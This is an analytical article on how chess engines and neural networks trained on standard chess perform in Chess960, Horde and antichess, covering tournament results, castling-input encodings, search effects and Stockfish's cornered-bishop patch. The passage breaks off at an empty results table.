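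Larger losses are possible. *The Best Starting Positions In Freestyle Chess*, by CoachJKane, describes start 604, where White's advantage is about 0.80 pawns, and shows a high-level game in which White lost nearly all of it on the first move. By the same formula, losing the whole advantage would be a drop of about 7 percentage points.

A poor first move would hardly matter between human players. CoachJKane analysed over 21 million games and found that an extra pawn of advantage in the starting position raised White's average score by only 0.4 percentage points. Engines would punish a poor first move more reliably, but a typical loss of 0.1 pawns would still lower the transformer's winning chance by only about one percentage point, so even a very strong opening habit might do little damage.

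### How arbitrary is Stockfish's choice?

Stockfish's best move is an unreliable standard when the alternatives are nearly as good. Nickel warns that the ranking is likely to keep changing with deeper search if the scores differ by less than 0.10. In start 959, all four listed moves are within 0.04 of each other. He also finds that three of the four listed moves usually stay among the best throughout the search, so the transformer's top-3 result is more informative than its exact matches.

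*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* has a formula for how clear such a choice is. If the best move is $\Delta$ better than the second-best, a player chooses it over the second-best with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the smallest difference that the player can reliably perceive, about 0.10 pawns for an expert. With the yearbook's scores, this gives 57% for start 959 and 90% for start 6. Missing Stockfish's move in the first position is much weaker evidence of a mistake than missing it in the second.

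Different Stockfish searches can produce different moves in the same position. Mészáros and colleagues labelled their data with moves from a quick Stockfish 16 search, then compared those labels with Stockfish 17's choices on 100 ordinary positions. The two agreed on 63 positions when Stockfish 17 searched to a depth of 20 plies and on 64 at 30 plies. Agreement is probably lower on shuffled starting positions, which have more near-equal moves, so the transformer's 22.7% should be judged against a realistic maximum well below 100%.

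Stockfish's suggestions sometimes leave out a move that it rates higher once the move is played. Start 48 is the mirror image of start 911, where the engine recommends a4, so the corresponding move is h4. In Beltrán's test, Stockfish suggested four other moves for start 48, rating them +0.1 or +0.2. When he played h4, the evaluation rose to +0.4.

Arbitrary choices between near-equal moves would add noise to the mirror comparison, but they would not make a player choose d4 five times as often as e4. The open question is how often this preference leads to a bad move.

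### A test with the released network

Mészáros and colleagues have released their code, datasets and trained network, so anyone can measure the gap between Stockfish's scores for the transformer's first move and the best move. The 959 positions have about 20 legal first moves each, so Stockfish would need to evaluate roughly 19,000 moves at a fixed depth. Treating all moves within 0.10 pawns of the best as equally good would remove most of the arbitrariness. The average gap should then be compared with that of a program that always plays d4. If the two are close, the transformer's choice hardly depends on the position.

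Existing engine studies cover parts of this. Nickel's four moves per position, searched to at least 40 plies, could already show how often d4 and c4 are among the best. *Opening Analysis for Chess960*, by ChristianStump, announced a project that looks for openings in about 20 million Stockfish 16 games from all the starting positions. Counting first moves in those games would show which ones Stockfish treats as interchangeable. *I Analyzed All 960 Freestyle chess Starting Positions with Stockfish 17* (Panagakos, 2026) used the same engine version and depth as the transformer study, but it reports scores for the starting positions, not individual moves.

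One of the main reasons to play d4 is that it opens a diagonal for the dark-squared bishop, but this only applies when the bishop starts on c1 or e1. Splitting the transformer's 360 d4 moves by the bishop's starting square would show whether this affects its choice. If it plays d4 just as often with the bishop on a1 or g1, its choice doesn't depend on opening the diagonal.

When a bishop starts on a1, a transformer may play d4 or c4 out of habit, or because it hasn't learned to open the bishop's diagonal by moving the b-pawn. Removing d4 and c4 from the output would help to distinguish these explanations. If the probability shifted to b3 and b4, that would suggest habit. A shift to e4 and f4 regardless of where the bishops stand would suggest that the model hasn't learned the pattern.

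The 34 illegal moves are also worth examining, because some may be standard opening moves that the transformer tried with a piece that cannot make them. For example, a piece that moves from g1 to f3 early in a standard game is nearly always a knight, but a bishop on g1 cannot make that move.

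## A standard-chess transformer playing Horde, where one side has no king

Horde changes both the starting position and the goal of the game, whereas Chess960 changes only the starting position. White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces on their usual squares. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every White pawn and promoted piece. Chess.com's *Horde Chess* traces the game to a variant that Lord Dunsany created in 1942.

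The pawns fill White's first four ranks, and four more stand on b5, c5, f5 and g5. Most of them block each other, so White has only eight legal first moves. According to PyChess' *Horde*, a pawn on the first rank may move two squares, like one on the second. Otherwise, the pieces move as in ordinary chess.

Mészáros and colleagues had their 270-million-parameter transformer, trained only on standard chess, play both sides of Horde. As White it has the usual goal but unfamiliar material, while as Black it has the usual army but a new goal. Comparing the two sides doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the material from that of the goal, because the network receives the whole board either way, and it never trained on boards with a missing king or more than eight pawns on a side.

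### Where the goal is stored

The transformer's input is a FEN string, which has no field for the variant's name. The only signs of Horde are the large number of pawns and the missing king, and nothing in training linked either to a different way to win.

Stockfish is programmed to search for checkmate, which Black cannot deliver in Horde, and Mészáros and colleagues give this as the reason they could not use it. Its evaluation also depends on a king. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish 14's evaluation network encodes each piece's square together with the square of the player's own king, so a side without a king has no valid encoding.

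Newer versions of Stockfish reject such positions. A change listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260318-1949* (2026) makes the program exit when it receives a position it cannot handle correctly. Another, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-1044* (2026), fixes a faulty check so that the program rejects any position with a pawn on the first or eighth rank, including Horde's starting position, which has eight such pawns.

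The tournament opponents were therefore versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine derived from Stockfish that supports many variants. Users can add their own variants by writing the rule changes into a configuration file, which the transformer doesn't have. In an example from Fairy-Stockfish's *Custom Variants*, a few lines replace the bishops with pieces that can move like a bishop or a knight.

### Results in Horde

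The transformer's moves were legal 94.74% of the time as White and 97.18% as Black, compared with 99.36% in Chess960. White has no king, so it cannot break a rule by moving a pinned piece or ignoring a check. White's illegal moves must all be ones that the piece cannot make, such as pushing a blocked pawn. At the start of the game, for example, the habitual d4 would be illegal because other pawns stand in front of the pawn on d2.

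In the Horde tournament, the transformer finished last of six with a score of 15%, behind Fairy-Stockfish level 0, which scored 27%. Fairy-Stockfish's levels may differ in strength from the Stockfish levels in the other two tournaments, so the results don't show how many Elo points the transformer lost by switching to Horde.

The transformer won 76 of its 500 games (15.2%), with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 45 in 250 as Black. The study's text mistakenly gives the total of 76 as the number of wins as Black, which would make 107 wins in all, or 21%, and contradict the reported score. The figure of 45 comes from the study's table of wins, in which the opponents won 205 of their 250 games as White, and from the reported share of draws, which is 0%.

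The same table gives each player's results by colour:

| Player | Games won as White | Games won as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Fairy-Stockfish level 4 | 83% | 92% |
| Fairy-Stockfish level 3 | 67% | 84% |
| Fairy-Stockfish level 2 | 40% | 62% |
| Fairy-Stockfish level 1 | 31% | 56% |
| Fairy-Stockfish level 0 | 16% | 37% |
| Transformer | 12% | 18% |

Mészáros and colleagues point out that the transformer did better as Black, with the new goal, than as White, with 36 pawns and the usual goal. With the corrected count, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twelve. Black is also the easier side. It won 58% of all games in the tournament, and they cite a figure of 52% from the Lichess database.

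The transformer gained less from playing Black than any other player did. Using the Elo formula, Fairy-Stockfish performed 155 to 200 Elo points better with Black than with White, depending on the level. The transformer performed about 75 points better, with a margin of error of about 85. This is weak evidence that the new goal hurt the transformer more than the unfamiliar material did.

Illegal moves make it harder to tell how many of the transformer's losses came from poor strategy. Under the assumptions of the Chess960 estimate, including that an illegal move loses the game, it would have played 40 legal moves in a row only 12% of the time as White ($0.9474^{40}$) and 32% of the time as Black. It won 12% of its games as White, so forfeits alone could account for nearly all its losses on that side. If illegal moves did not lose the game, or if games were much shorter, poor strategy would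 have to explain more of the losses.

On Lichess, the transformer reached a Horde rating of 1178 ± 68, better than 8.4% of players, compared with 42.9% in Chess960. The Horde rating comes from 50 games, 76% of them against people. The transformer won 14%, drew 32% and lost 54%, for a score of 30% against opponents rated 1650 on average. The Elo formula predicts a score of only 6% for a player rated 1178 against such opponents, so the exact rating is uncertain, as it was in Chess960. The transformer's weakness at Horde is much clearer, since it also finished last in the tournament.

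The transformer is prone to repeating positions, so its Lichess draws could help show whether it pursued Black's goal in Horde of capturing every White piece. A position cannot repeat while White has only pawns, because pawns never move backwards. Any draw by repetition must therefore have come after a promotion. If the transformer was playing Black in such a game and could have captured the remaining pieces, it may have failed to pursue the new goal. The study does not split the draws by colour.

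### Capturing as a habit and as a goal

The network learned nothing while it played Horde, because its training had ended, so any tendency to capture was already there. Mészáros and colleagues nevertheless write that, as Black, the model "learns the strategy that capturing pieces is advantageous".

In standard chess, players usually capture because having more pieces makes it easier to give checkmate. Stockfish's best move is therefore often to take something the opponent has left unprotected, and a network that copies Stockfish learns to do the same. But Ruoss and colleagues also describe a game in which their 270M transformer gave up material for a longer-term advantage against a person rated 2145.

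In Horde, capturing everything is how Black wins. A network that keeps taking unprotected pawns out of habit therefore does much the same as one that has adapted to the new goal. Let $C$ be the observation that the transformer captures pawns, $G$ the hypothesis that it has adapted and $H$ the hypothesis that it is following its old habit. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(G \mid C)}{P(H \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid G)}{P(C \mid H)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(H)}.$$

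Both hypotheses predict captures, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and observing captures barely changes the odds. The transformer's wins as Black don't change the odds much either, because capturing out of habit would also win some games.

A few tests within Horde could separate the hypotheses better. One is to take positions with Black to move, replace a harmless white pawn with a king, and compare the network's move probabilities with and without the king. If captures are equally likely in both cases, the network is not responding to the change of goal. The comparison should leave out checks, because removing the king turns them into ordinary moves and shifts their probability to other moves.

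Another test is to add a program to the tournament that captures whenever it can and otherwise moves at random. If it wins as often with Black as the transformer does, capturing whenever possible is enough to explain the transformer's wins. The transformer could also be tested on positions with only a few white pawns left. A standard network has learned to finish such games by attacking the king, so without one it may move aimlessly instead of capturing the last pawns.

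### Antichess as a test

In antichess, capturing works against the goal. According to Lichess' *Antichess*, a player wins by losing all their pieces or being stalemated, and must capture whenever they can. The king can be captured like any other piece, there is no castling, and pawns may promote to kings.

Because captures are compulsory, a player can force the opponent to take one piece after another. *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant* (Algeskog, Erngård et al., 2024) shows a position in which White has only a rook left and still loses, because the rook has to capture all of Black's pieces. The transformer's favourite first move, d4, also has a different effect here, because Black can play e5 and White's pawn has to take.

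To run a standard network on antichess, an experimenter would delete every move that the capture rule forbids. If only one capture remains, the move is forced and uninformative, so the useful positions are those with no captures or with several.

| Situation in antichess | Carried-over habit | Adaptation to the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| No capture is available | Protects its pieces | Offers pieces that the opponent must take |
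| Several captures are available | Takes a valuable piece where nothing can recapture | Takes where the opponent must recapture |
| The opponent attacks the king | Moves the king away or blocks the attack | Leaves the king there if losing it helps |
| Result against random legal moves | Probably below 50% | Above 50% |

The last row is the simplest test. A network with no useful antichess skill should score about 50% against a program that picks legal moves at random. A network skilled at keeping its pieces should score lower, because the aim in antichess is to lose them. Promotion has to be handled separately, since the network's 1,968 outputs include no promotion to a king.

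An action-value network rates every legal move, so as a further check the experimenter could have it play the move with the lowest expected win percentage instead of the highest. If this reversed version beats the random program while the normal version loses to it, the network's ratings contain relevant information about winning and losing pieces, but the normal version applies it to the wrong goal. The reversal would be imperfect because some of the lowest-rated moves only expose the king to checkmate, which does not matter in antichess.

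An unchanged network has little basis for adapting to a variant, because its input doesn't include the goal of the game. Apart from castling rights, the starting position in antichess gives the network the same input as in standard chess, so it would have to choose the same move for two opposite goals. The missing king in Horde doesn't identify the goal either, because a king can also be captured in antichess, where Black should then avoid capturing the remaining pieces. If Horde were changed so that Black won by losing its own army, the transformer's move probabilities would stay the same.

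Testing an unchanged network can measure how much its standard-chess training hurts its play in antichess, but a fair test of adaptation must give the network some information about the new goal. The experimenter could add a search that applies the antichess rules, or continue training the network on a limited number of antichess games.

No published study appears to have tested a standard chess network on antichess, but suitable opponents already exist. Fairy-Stockfish supports both antichess and Horde, and Algeskog and colleagues trained a small antichess network from scratch through self-play. Their engine plays at an intermediate level, so its moves are a weaker guide to good play than those of the AlphaZero agents retrained for other variants.

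### A reversed goal in Hex

The closest experiment uses Hex, in which each player places stones to connect two opposite edges of the board. In Misère Hex, the player who makes the connection loses. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, trained a separate AlphaZero-style network for each version and then tested each network on the other version.

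On an 11×11 board, the Hex network won none of its 300 games of Misère Hex against the network trained for that game, and the Misère network won none of its 300 games of Hex against the Hex network. Both players used 800 search passes per move under the correct rules, so search did not make up for training on the opposite goal.

Changing the board size hurt performance much less. A Hex network trained on a 9×9 board won 56% of its games on an 11×11 board against the network trained on that size. The reversed goal is therefore a more likely cause of the zero scores than a general inability to handle new conditions. But Soemers and colleagues did not include a random player in this comparison. A network with no useful knowledge would probably also lose every game to a trained opponent, so the zero scores do not show that earlier training makes a network play worse than random.

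Soemers and colleagues then trained the 11×11 Hex network for 20 more hours on Misère Hex. It won 98% of its games against a network that had trained for 20 hours on Misère Hex alone. When they reset its final layers before the extra training, it still won 93%. Much of what the network had learned about Hex was therefore useful for the opposite goal after further training. However, a network first trained on a 19×19 board won only 3% after the same extra training.

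The same design would suit antichess. An experimenter could continue training a standard chess network on antichess, train a second network from random weights, and record how many games each needs before it starts offering its pieces. If the standard network needs more games, its earlier training is interfering with the new learning. If it needs fewer, its knowledge of how pieces attack and protect each other is still useful when the goal is to lose them.

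## Leela Chess Zero in Chess960, with standard and retrained networks

Unlike the search-free transformers, Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) combines a neural network with a search that applies the variant's own rules. It has played Chess960 against strong engines for years, mostly with networks trained on standard chess, and its developers have also trained networks on Chess960 from scratch. Nobody appears to have published a fair match between the two kinds of network, so the evidence comes from tournament results and forum posts.

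Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, started the project. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, volunteers' computers play the training games.

### How a standard network receives castling rights

In *Optimized Kernels in MobileNet Architectures for Computer Chess*, Mathiot, Goudet and Cazenave describe Lc0's classic input as 112 planes, which are 8 × 8 grids like AlphaZero's. The current position and the seven before it each take up 13 planes: six for the pieces of the player to move, six for the opponent's pieces and one that marks repetitions. The remaining eight planes hold other information.

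Four of those eight planes hold the castling rights, one for each player and side. In the code of lczerolens, a software library that prepares positions for Lc0's networks, each of these planes contains 64 ones if the player may still castle on that side and 64 zeros if not, so it doesn't give the rook's square.

In the Chess960 game discussed in *Chess960 Superhumans!*, White starts with a bishop on a1, rooks on d1 and h1, and the king on g1. The queenside castling plane is full of ones, but the rook it refers to is on d1. In a standard network's training, that plane was full of ones only when White's king was on e1 and a rook was on a1. Both rooks start in the corners in 108 of the 960 positions.

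A network trained on Chess960 could learn that a castling right on one side of the king belongs to the only rook on that side. This rule fails when both rooks are on the same side. Suppose White starts with rooks on d1 and h1, brings the h1 rook out through h3 and later returns it to b1. Both rooks are now to the left of the king, but only the one on d1 may castle. The queenside castling plane is the same as before, and nothing in the current position identifies which rook has the right. The earlier positions in the input may show which rook moved, but they go back only seven plies. After that, further training cannot help because the input no longer contains this information.

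### The format added in version 0.25

Lc0 could play Chess960 before it could train networks for it. Leela Chess Zero's *v0.23.0 rc1*, from November 2019, added Chess960 castling and support for compatible network files, but no training code. The training code followed in spring 2020, as announced in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*.

The forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?* quotes the notes for a test release of that version. They list three kinds of training data: the existing format, a new one that can encode Chess960 castling, and an extension of the new one that flips and rotates the board to give equivalent positions the same input. For example, once neither player can castle, a position and its mirror image are equivalent, so the network no longer has to learn both. This would not remove a preference for d4 over e4 in the opening, because both players can usually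 still castle then.

The input still has 112 planes. Leela Chess Zero's *C++ interface* defines each plane as a set of marked squares and a value for them, so a plane can mark just the rook that may castle instead of all 64 squares. The network file specifies the planes' format, so a standard network still receives the old yes-or-no planes even in a newer version of the program.

### The tournament of November 2020

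The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) held a Chess960 event, FRC2, in November 2020. According to *TCEC FRC2* (2020), two rounds of leagues reduced the field from 16 engines to four: Lc0, Stockfish, Komodo and AllieStein, another engine with an AlphaZero-style network. Lc0 was the only engine still unbeaten at that stage, as Nay Lin Tun (2020) noted in *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!*.

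The replies in that thread are forum testimony and include no game files or test settings. One poster passed on a chat message from Tilps, an Lc0 developer, who called the J92-330 network "clueless about the specifics of FRC castling". Tilps's example was which of the opponent's rooks could still castle, which the old planes leave out. A related training run had included some Chess960 positions, but Tilps did not know whether any of them had reached J92, so the network was at least close to a standard one.

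Kai Laskos, a tester, wrote that older Lc0 networks had performed more than 50 Elo points worse in Chess960 than in standard chess. Another poster, Alayan Feh, mentioned that Lc0 had drawn all six of its games against Ethereal in the previous round, although Lc0 was rated about 200 points higher on a standard-chess list.

The six draws are weak evidence of a loss of strength, because their probability depends heavily on how often such games are drawn. A 200-point advantage means an expected score of 76%. If Lc0 never lost, it would win 52% of the games and draw 48%, and six draws in a row would have a probability of about 1%. But strong engines on fast hardware draw much more often than that from balanced positions. If 80% of games between these two end in draws, the probability is 26%.

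Lc0 then finished first in the four-engine league, ahead of Stockfish, according to *TCEC S20 Underway; CCC Less Uncertain* (2020). Stockfish won the 50-game final with 8 wins, 42 draws and no losses. Its 58% score corresponds to an advantage of 56 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 36. In the standard-chess final, which ended the month before, Stockfish scored 54.5% against Lc0, an advantage of 31 points. The difference between the two matches is in the same direction as Laskos's estimate, but it could easily be due to chance.

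Lc0 did not reach the final of the next Chess960 event. Stockfish and KomodoDragon played it, according to *TCEC C960 FRC3* (2021). The column in the computer-games periodical *ICGA Journal* uses a game from the same event, but it was between Vajolet2 and SlowChess, so it gives no evidence of Lc0's strength.

### Ten finals against Stockfish

Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* provides a longer series of results, listing the matches in which Stockfish won its titles. Ten of them were 50-game finals against Lc0 from shuffled positions. The table compares each of these finals with the 100-game standard-chess Superfinal that the two engines played closest to it in time.

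| Shuffled final | Date | Stockfish's score | Its score in the nearest standard Superfinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRC 2 | Nov 2020 | 58% | 54.5% |
| FRC 4 | Dec 2021–Jan 2022 | 54% | 56% |
| FRC 5 | Jul 2022 | 54% | 58.5% |
| DFRC 1 | Jul–Aug 2022 | 59% | 58.5% |
| FRC 6 | May 2023 | 53% | 52% |
| DFRC 2 | May–Jun 2023 | 53% | 52% |
| FRD 1 | Nov–Dec 2023 | 51% | 52% |
| FRD 2 | Jun–Jul 2024 | 56% | 57% |
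| FRD 3 | Feb 2025 | 51% | 58.5% |
| FRD 4 | Sep–Oct 2025 | 54% | 57.5% |

FRD stands for "Fischer Random Double", TCEC's name for the events since late 2023. Over all ten shuffled finals, Stockfish scored 54.3% against Lc0, a lead of about 30 Elo points. In the eight standard Superfinals, it scored 55.8%, a lead of about 40 points. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is well within the margin of error, which is nearly 4 percentage points. The results since 2020 therefore show no sign that shuffling the pieces hurts Lc0 more than it hurts Stockfish.

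A lack of Chess960 training could hurt Leela and Stockfish equally. Feh wrote in 2020 that Stockfish's evaluation network had not trained on Chess960 at all. The choice of openings also affects the match score. Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Fischer Random Chess final to cap quadruple crown* mentions a set of openings in the semifinals of the 2022 event that strongly favoured one side. When each engine plays both sides of such an opening, they often win one game each, which pulls the score towards 50%.

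Lc0 probably played most of these finals with standard networks. Leela Chess Zero's list of networks gives BT4-spsa-1740 as the network for TCEC and other competitions, and includes no separate network for Chess960. Ethereal brought a network optimised for Chess960 to the July 2022 event. It drew its games with Lc0 in the group stage and finished ahead on a tiebreak, but Lc0 and Stockfish both finished well ahead of it in the last league. Ethereal was already the weaker engine, so these results don't show how much its Chess960 network helped.

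Rating lists are less useful here. The Chess960 list in Banks (2025), *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)*, ranks Lc0 45th at 3467, 614 points behind Stockfish. That version ran on an ordinary processor with network 791556, but Lc0 is built for graphics cards, and the list includes no version running on one. The hardware and the network probably account for most of the gap, since the gap in the TCEC finals was about 30 points. The accompanying DFRC list doesn't include Lc0.

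### How search can hide a poor prior

An engine can play well in Chess960 even if its policy network gives the right moves a low probability. At each position in its search, a program on AlphaZero's pattern follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_a},$$

where $Q_a$ is the average result of the search passes through move $a$, $P_a$ is its prior, $n_a$ is the number of passes through it, $N$ is the number of passes through the position, and $c$ is a constant. A large prior brings a move many early visits. As the visits add up, the second term shrinks and the average result matters more.

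Suppose a habitual move has a prior of 60% and a value of 0.05, while a better move has a prior of 2% and a value of 0.15. With $c = 2$, a starting value of 0 for unvisited moves and no other moves, the search first tries the better move after about 37 passes. After about 530 passes, the better move has the most visits, so the program would play it.

If the better move's prior is 0.2%, the search first tries it after about 610 passes. At 800 passes, the number AlphaZero used per move in training, the habitual move is still well ahead. The better move overtakes it after about 1,200 passes, which would take AlphaZero a small fraction of a second at its match speed. A tournament engine can therefore recover from a very poor prior at the first move of its search. Positions deeper in the search get far fewer passes, so the engine may miss good moves there, and the poor prior makes its search less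 efficient.

Search can correct the prior only if the value network rates the better move higher. Castling is a favourable case because it leads to a position much more like those in the network's training. The program generates legal moves from the Chess960 rules, so it can try castling with a rook on d1 even if that move never appeared in training. Afterwards the king and rook are on their usual squares, and the player's castling planes are all zeros, as they are after castling in standard chess. The value network is more likely to misjudge positions while both players postpone castling, because the search may not go deep enough to reach the positions that follow it.

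Mészáros and colleagues measured a large loss of strength in their search-free transformer, which fits this explanation. But the transformer also learned from different games than Lc0 and by a different method, so search may not be the only reason Lc0 did better.

*LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0-rc1* adds modes that play from the policy network or the value network alone, so it can be used to test whether search hides a poor prior in Chess960. If it does, the policy-only mode should lose many more Elo points than the full program when moving from standard chess to Chess960. The opponents should be the same in both kinds of chess, and the games should start from the first move, when the positions are least familiar.

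Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) made a similar comparison for endgames with three or four pieces in *On the Road to Perfection?*. They counted the errors made by Lc0's policy network alone and by the full program, checking both against tables that give the result of every such position under perfect play. No such tables exist for Chess960 openings, so a deep Stockfish search would have to serve as the standard there.

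### Networks trained on Chess960

In April 2020, Karlson Pfannschmidt announced in the forum thread about version 0.25 that the team had already trained a Chess960 network, number 712574, to test the new code. He called it a very small test run and suggested trying it against weaker engines. One tester found it "pretty weak" compared with Lc0 in normal chess and began testing network 591226 as a baseline. Another poster objected that 712574 had been trained for only one day and should be compared with other networks with the same amount of training.

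After one day of training from scratch, a network may still be learning skills that every form of chess requires, such as not losing pieces. Network 591226 was the last one from a completed training run, T59, so if it beats 712574, the reason could simply be that it trained for longer.

A later run, T71.4, produced network 714700, also trained from scratch on Chess960. It has 19 blocks of layers with 256 filters each (a filter detects one pattern across the board), while 591226 has 10 blocks with 128. The number of weights in the blocks grows with the number of blocks and the square of the number of filters, so 714700 has about

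$$\frac{19 \times 256^2}{10 \times 128^2} = 7.6$$

times as many. A comparison with 591226 would now be unfair in the other direction. The closest match in size on the project's list is the standard network 42850, with 20 blocks of 256 filters, which was the last network of run T40.

The tester in the 2020 thread had used 42850 in Allie, a related engine, and thought it did "amazingly well" in Chess960, but he guessed that a network trained on Chess960 would be 100 to 150 Elo points stronger. He expected the benefit to come early in the game, because later positions look much like standard chess. No published match between 714700 and 42850 appears to have tested his guess.

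Such a match should include games in both standard chess and Chess960. If 714700 wins in both, it may just be the better network. If it wins only in Chess960, training on shuffled positions probably made the difference. The two networks would also need a similar amount of training, but the project's list doesn't include how much each one had.

If 714700 uses the new input planes, it also receives better information about castling than the other network. To control for this, some of the games could start from shuffled positions in which neither side can castle. Both networks would then have the same information about castling, so any remaining advantage for 714700 would most likely come from its experience with unusual piece placements.

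A new pair of networks, one trained on standard chess and the other on Chess960 for the same length of time, would be better still, but is unlikely soon. In April, *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026) reposted a message from the developers about interruptions to training since January, after a storage server went offline during a move. The developers' plans include experiments with different network inputs, but no Chess960 run.

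## Stockfish's evaluation network and the cornered bishop in Chess960

A search also depends on how accurately its value network evaluates positions. Stockfish's first network was trained only on standard chess, and it misjudged positions with a cornered bishop, which are common in Chess960. The developers corrected this with a few lines of hand-written code in 2021 and again with further training on shuffled positions in 2022. They measured the gain in Elo each time.

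### A small network inside a fast search

Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a hand-written formula, now known as the classical evaluation. In August 2020 its programmers added a small neural network called NNUE (from "efficiently updatable neural network"), a design that came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network gained about 93 Elo in tests over 60,000 games of standard chess.

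NNUE is a value network, so it returns one score for a position and no move probabilities. Stockfish finds its moves by alpha-beta search, which drops a line as soon as that line can no longer affect the choice of move. The network scores the positions at the ends of the remaining lines, and it has to be very fast because there are millions of these positions per second.

Most of the speed comes from the first layer. According to *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), the early version had two input lists, each with 41,024 entries that are 0 or 1. Each list belongs to one of the two kings, and an entry stands for a combination such as "White's king is on g1 and a white bishop is on a1". There are 64 king squares, and for each of them 10 kinds of other piece on 64 squares plus one spare entry, which makes 64 × 641 = 41,024. If $A$ is the set of entries that equal 1, and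 $W_i$ holds the 256 weights of entry $i$, the first layer computes

$$h = b + \sum_{i \in A} W_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant. When a bishop moves, the program subtracts the weights for its old square and adds those for its new one. Only a king move forces it to recompute a list's sum from scratch. This layer has about 10.5 million weights, while the three layers after it have only about 17,500 in total.

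The network's input doesn't include castling rights, so it avoids the notation problems of the transformers and of Lc0's old input planes. Stockfish's search applies the castling rules.

Birchfield (2020) wrote in *Chess engines that are tuned/trained to chess960* that Stockfish used no Chess960 games in training or tuning. Joerg Oster replied that the developers had tuned some terms of the classical evaluation on such games. Stockfish therefore had some hand-written Chess960 knowledge that its new network lacked.

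### A bishop with one way out

The starting position below comes from the game in *Chess960 Superhumans!*. Capital letters are White's pieces, N is a knight, and the asterisks mark the empty squares on the long diagonal from a1 to h8.

```
8   b n n r q b k r
7   p p p p p p p p
6   . . . . . * . .
5   . . . . * . . .
4   . . . * . . . .
3   . . * . . . . .
2   P P P P P P P P
1   B N N R Q B K R

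    a b c d e f g h
```

White's bishop on a1 can leave the corner only through b2, where White has a pawn. A bishop on c1, its usual square, can leave through b2 once the b-pawn has moved or through d2 once the d-pawn has, and White usually wants to move the d-pawn anyway. If a black piece or pawn reaches b3, it blocks the b-pawn, and the bishop on a1 may stay out of play for the rest of the game unless the pawn can capture something on a3 or c3.

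A bishop on a1 can also be one of White's best pieces once the b-pawn has moved. Matthew Sadler, the grandmaster who wrote the column, points out that b3 or b4 activates this bishop immediately, whereas in standard chess White needs another move to put the bishop on b2.

In standard chess, a white bishop can never stand on a1 behind a white pawn on b2, because the bishop can reach a1 only through b2 and no white pawn can move back to b2 afterwards. In Chess960, 44% of starting positions have a bishop shut in a corner.

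A network trained on standard games learns weights for a bishop on a1 and a pawn on b2, but its training positions never contain both together. The first layer adds the two sets of weights. The small layers after it would have to detect that the combination is bad, and training does not reward them for this. They may even score the bishop too highly, because in standard chess a bishop on a1 usually has a long diagonal in front of it.

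Stockfish's classical evaluation had a penalty for a bishop cornered behind its own pawn. A comment in the 2022 source code calls this "a very serious problem", especially when the pawn can't advance. The network did not learn this penalty, although the early networks were trained on Stockfish's own scores. Those scores came from standard chess games, in which the penalty never applied.

### The patch of March 2021

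The first correction copied the missing term from the classical evaluation. In the form it had in 2022, the code checks each corner for a bishop with its own pawn diagonally in front. If $v$ is the network's score for the side to move, $n$ is the number of that side's cornered bishops and $m$ is the opponent's number, the corrected score is

$$v' = v - 150\,(n - m).$$

The correction applies only in Chess960 mode. A pawn was worth 208 units on the classical evaluation's scale, according to *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (VandeVondele, 2022), which replaced that scale. The correction therefore subtracts about 0.7 pawns for each cornered bishop.

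In the position above, the correction starts at zero because Black's bishop on a8 is stuck behind the b7 pawn in the same way. After White plays b3, only Black has a cornered bishop, and White's score rises by 150 units. The patch thus rewards opening the diagonal before the opponent does.

Vizvezdenec (2021, *Dev Builds » 20210319-1058*) tested the patch on a local machine because Fishtest, the project's shared testing system, did not support Chess960 at the time. In 10,000 fast games from Chess960 starting positions, the patched version won 2,226, lost 993 and drew 6,781. This score of 56.2% corresponds to a gain of 43 Elo points, with a margin of error of about 4, which Vizvezdenec rounded to 40.

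The gain must have come from fewer than half of the games. In 540 of the 960 starting positions, no bishop starts in a corner, so the pattern can never arise. The two versions then play identically apart from chance and should each score 50%. If the test used all starting positions equally often, the patched version must have scored about 64% in the games that started with a cornered bishop, which means this single term gave it an advantage of about 100 Elo in those games.

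Other testers' figures vary. In *SF just got +40 ELO patch!*, Uski (2021) reported that a test by Mehmet Karaman found a gain of only 6 Elo, and later mentioned another test that also found 40 Elo. Karaman then replied that the difference between "two chess engines" in his test was 54 Elo without an opening book. He did not name the engines, so it is unclear whether he was correcting the figure of 6 or describing a different match. Vizvezdenec's test is much better documented than either figure.

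Eight days after the patch, mstembera (2021) replaced it with a simpler version in *Dev Builds » 20210327-1603*. In 40,000 Chess960 games, one version won 9,646 and the other 9,647. The exact form of the penalty apparently mattered little, as long as the evaluation had one.

Progress also came from a better network. Stockfish 14 included the patch and a larger network, trained on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. According to its release note, it was about 90 Elo stronger than version 13 at fast Chess960. So a better network can gain strength in Chess960 without training on it, because most of what happens in a Chess960 game also happens in standard chess.

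### Retraining with shuffled positions

In July 2022 the developers changed the network itself by training it further on a mixture of their best earlier data, mostly from Leela, and positions from DFRC games. DFRC has 960² = 921,600 starting positions (*TCEC C960 FRC4*, 2022), and White and Black have matching back ranks in only 960 of them.

Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* reports the results of games between the new network and the old one in all three kinds of chess. Fishtest's short time control gives each engine about ten seconds for a game, and the long one gives about a minute. The last column counts game pairs, in which the two versions play the same opening twice with colours reversed. The Elo figures for standard chess are calculated from the game results by the usual formula.

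| Test | Wins | Losses | Draws | Elo gain | Pairs won per pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
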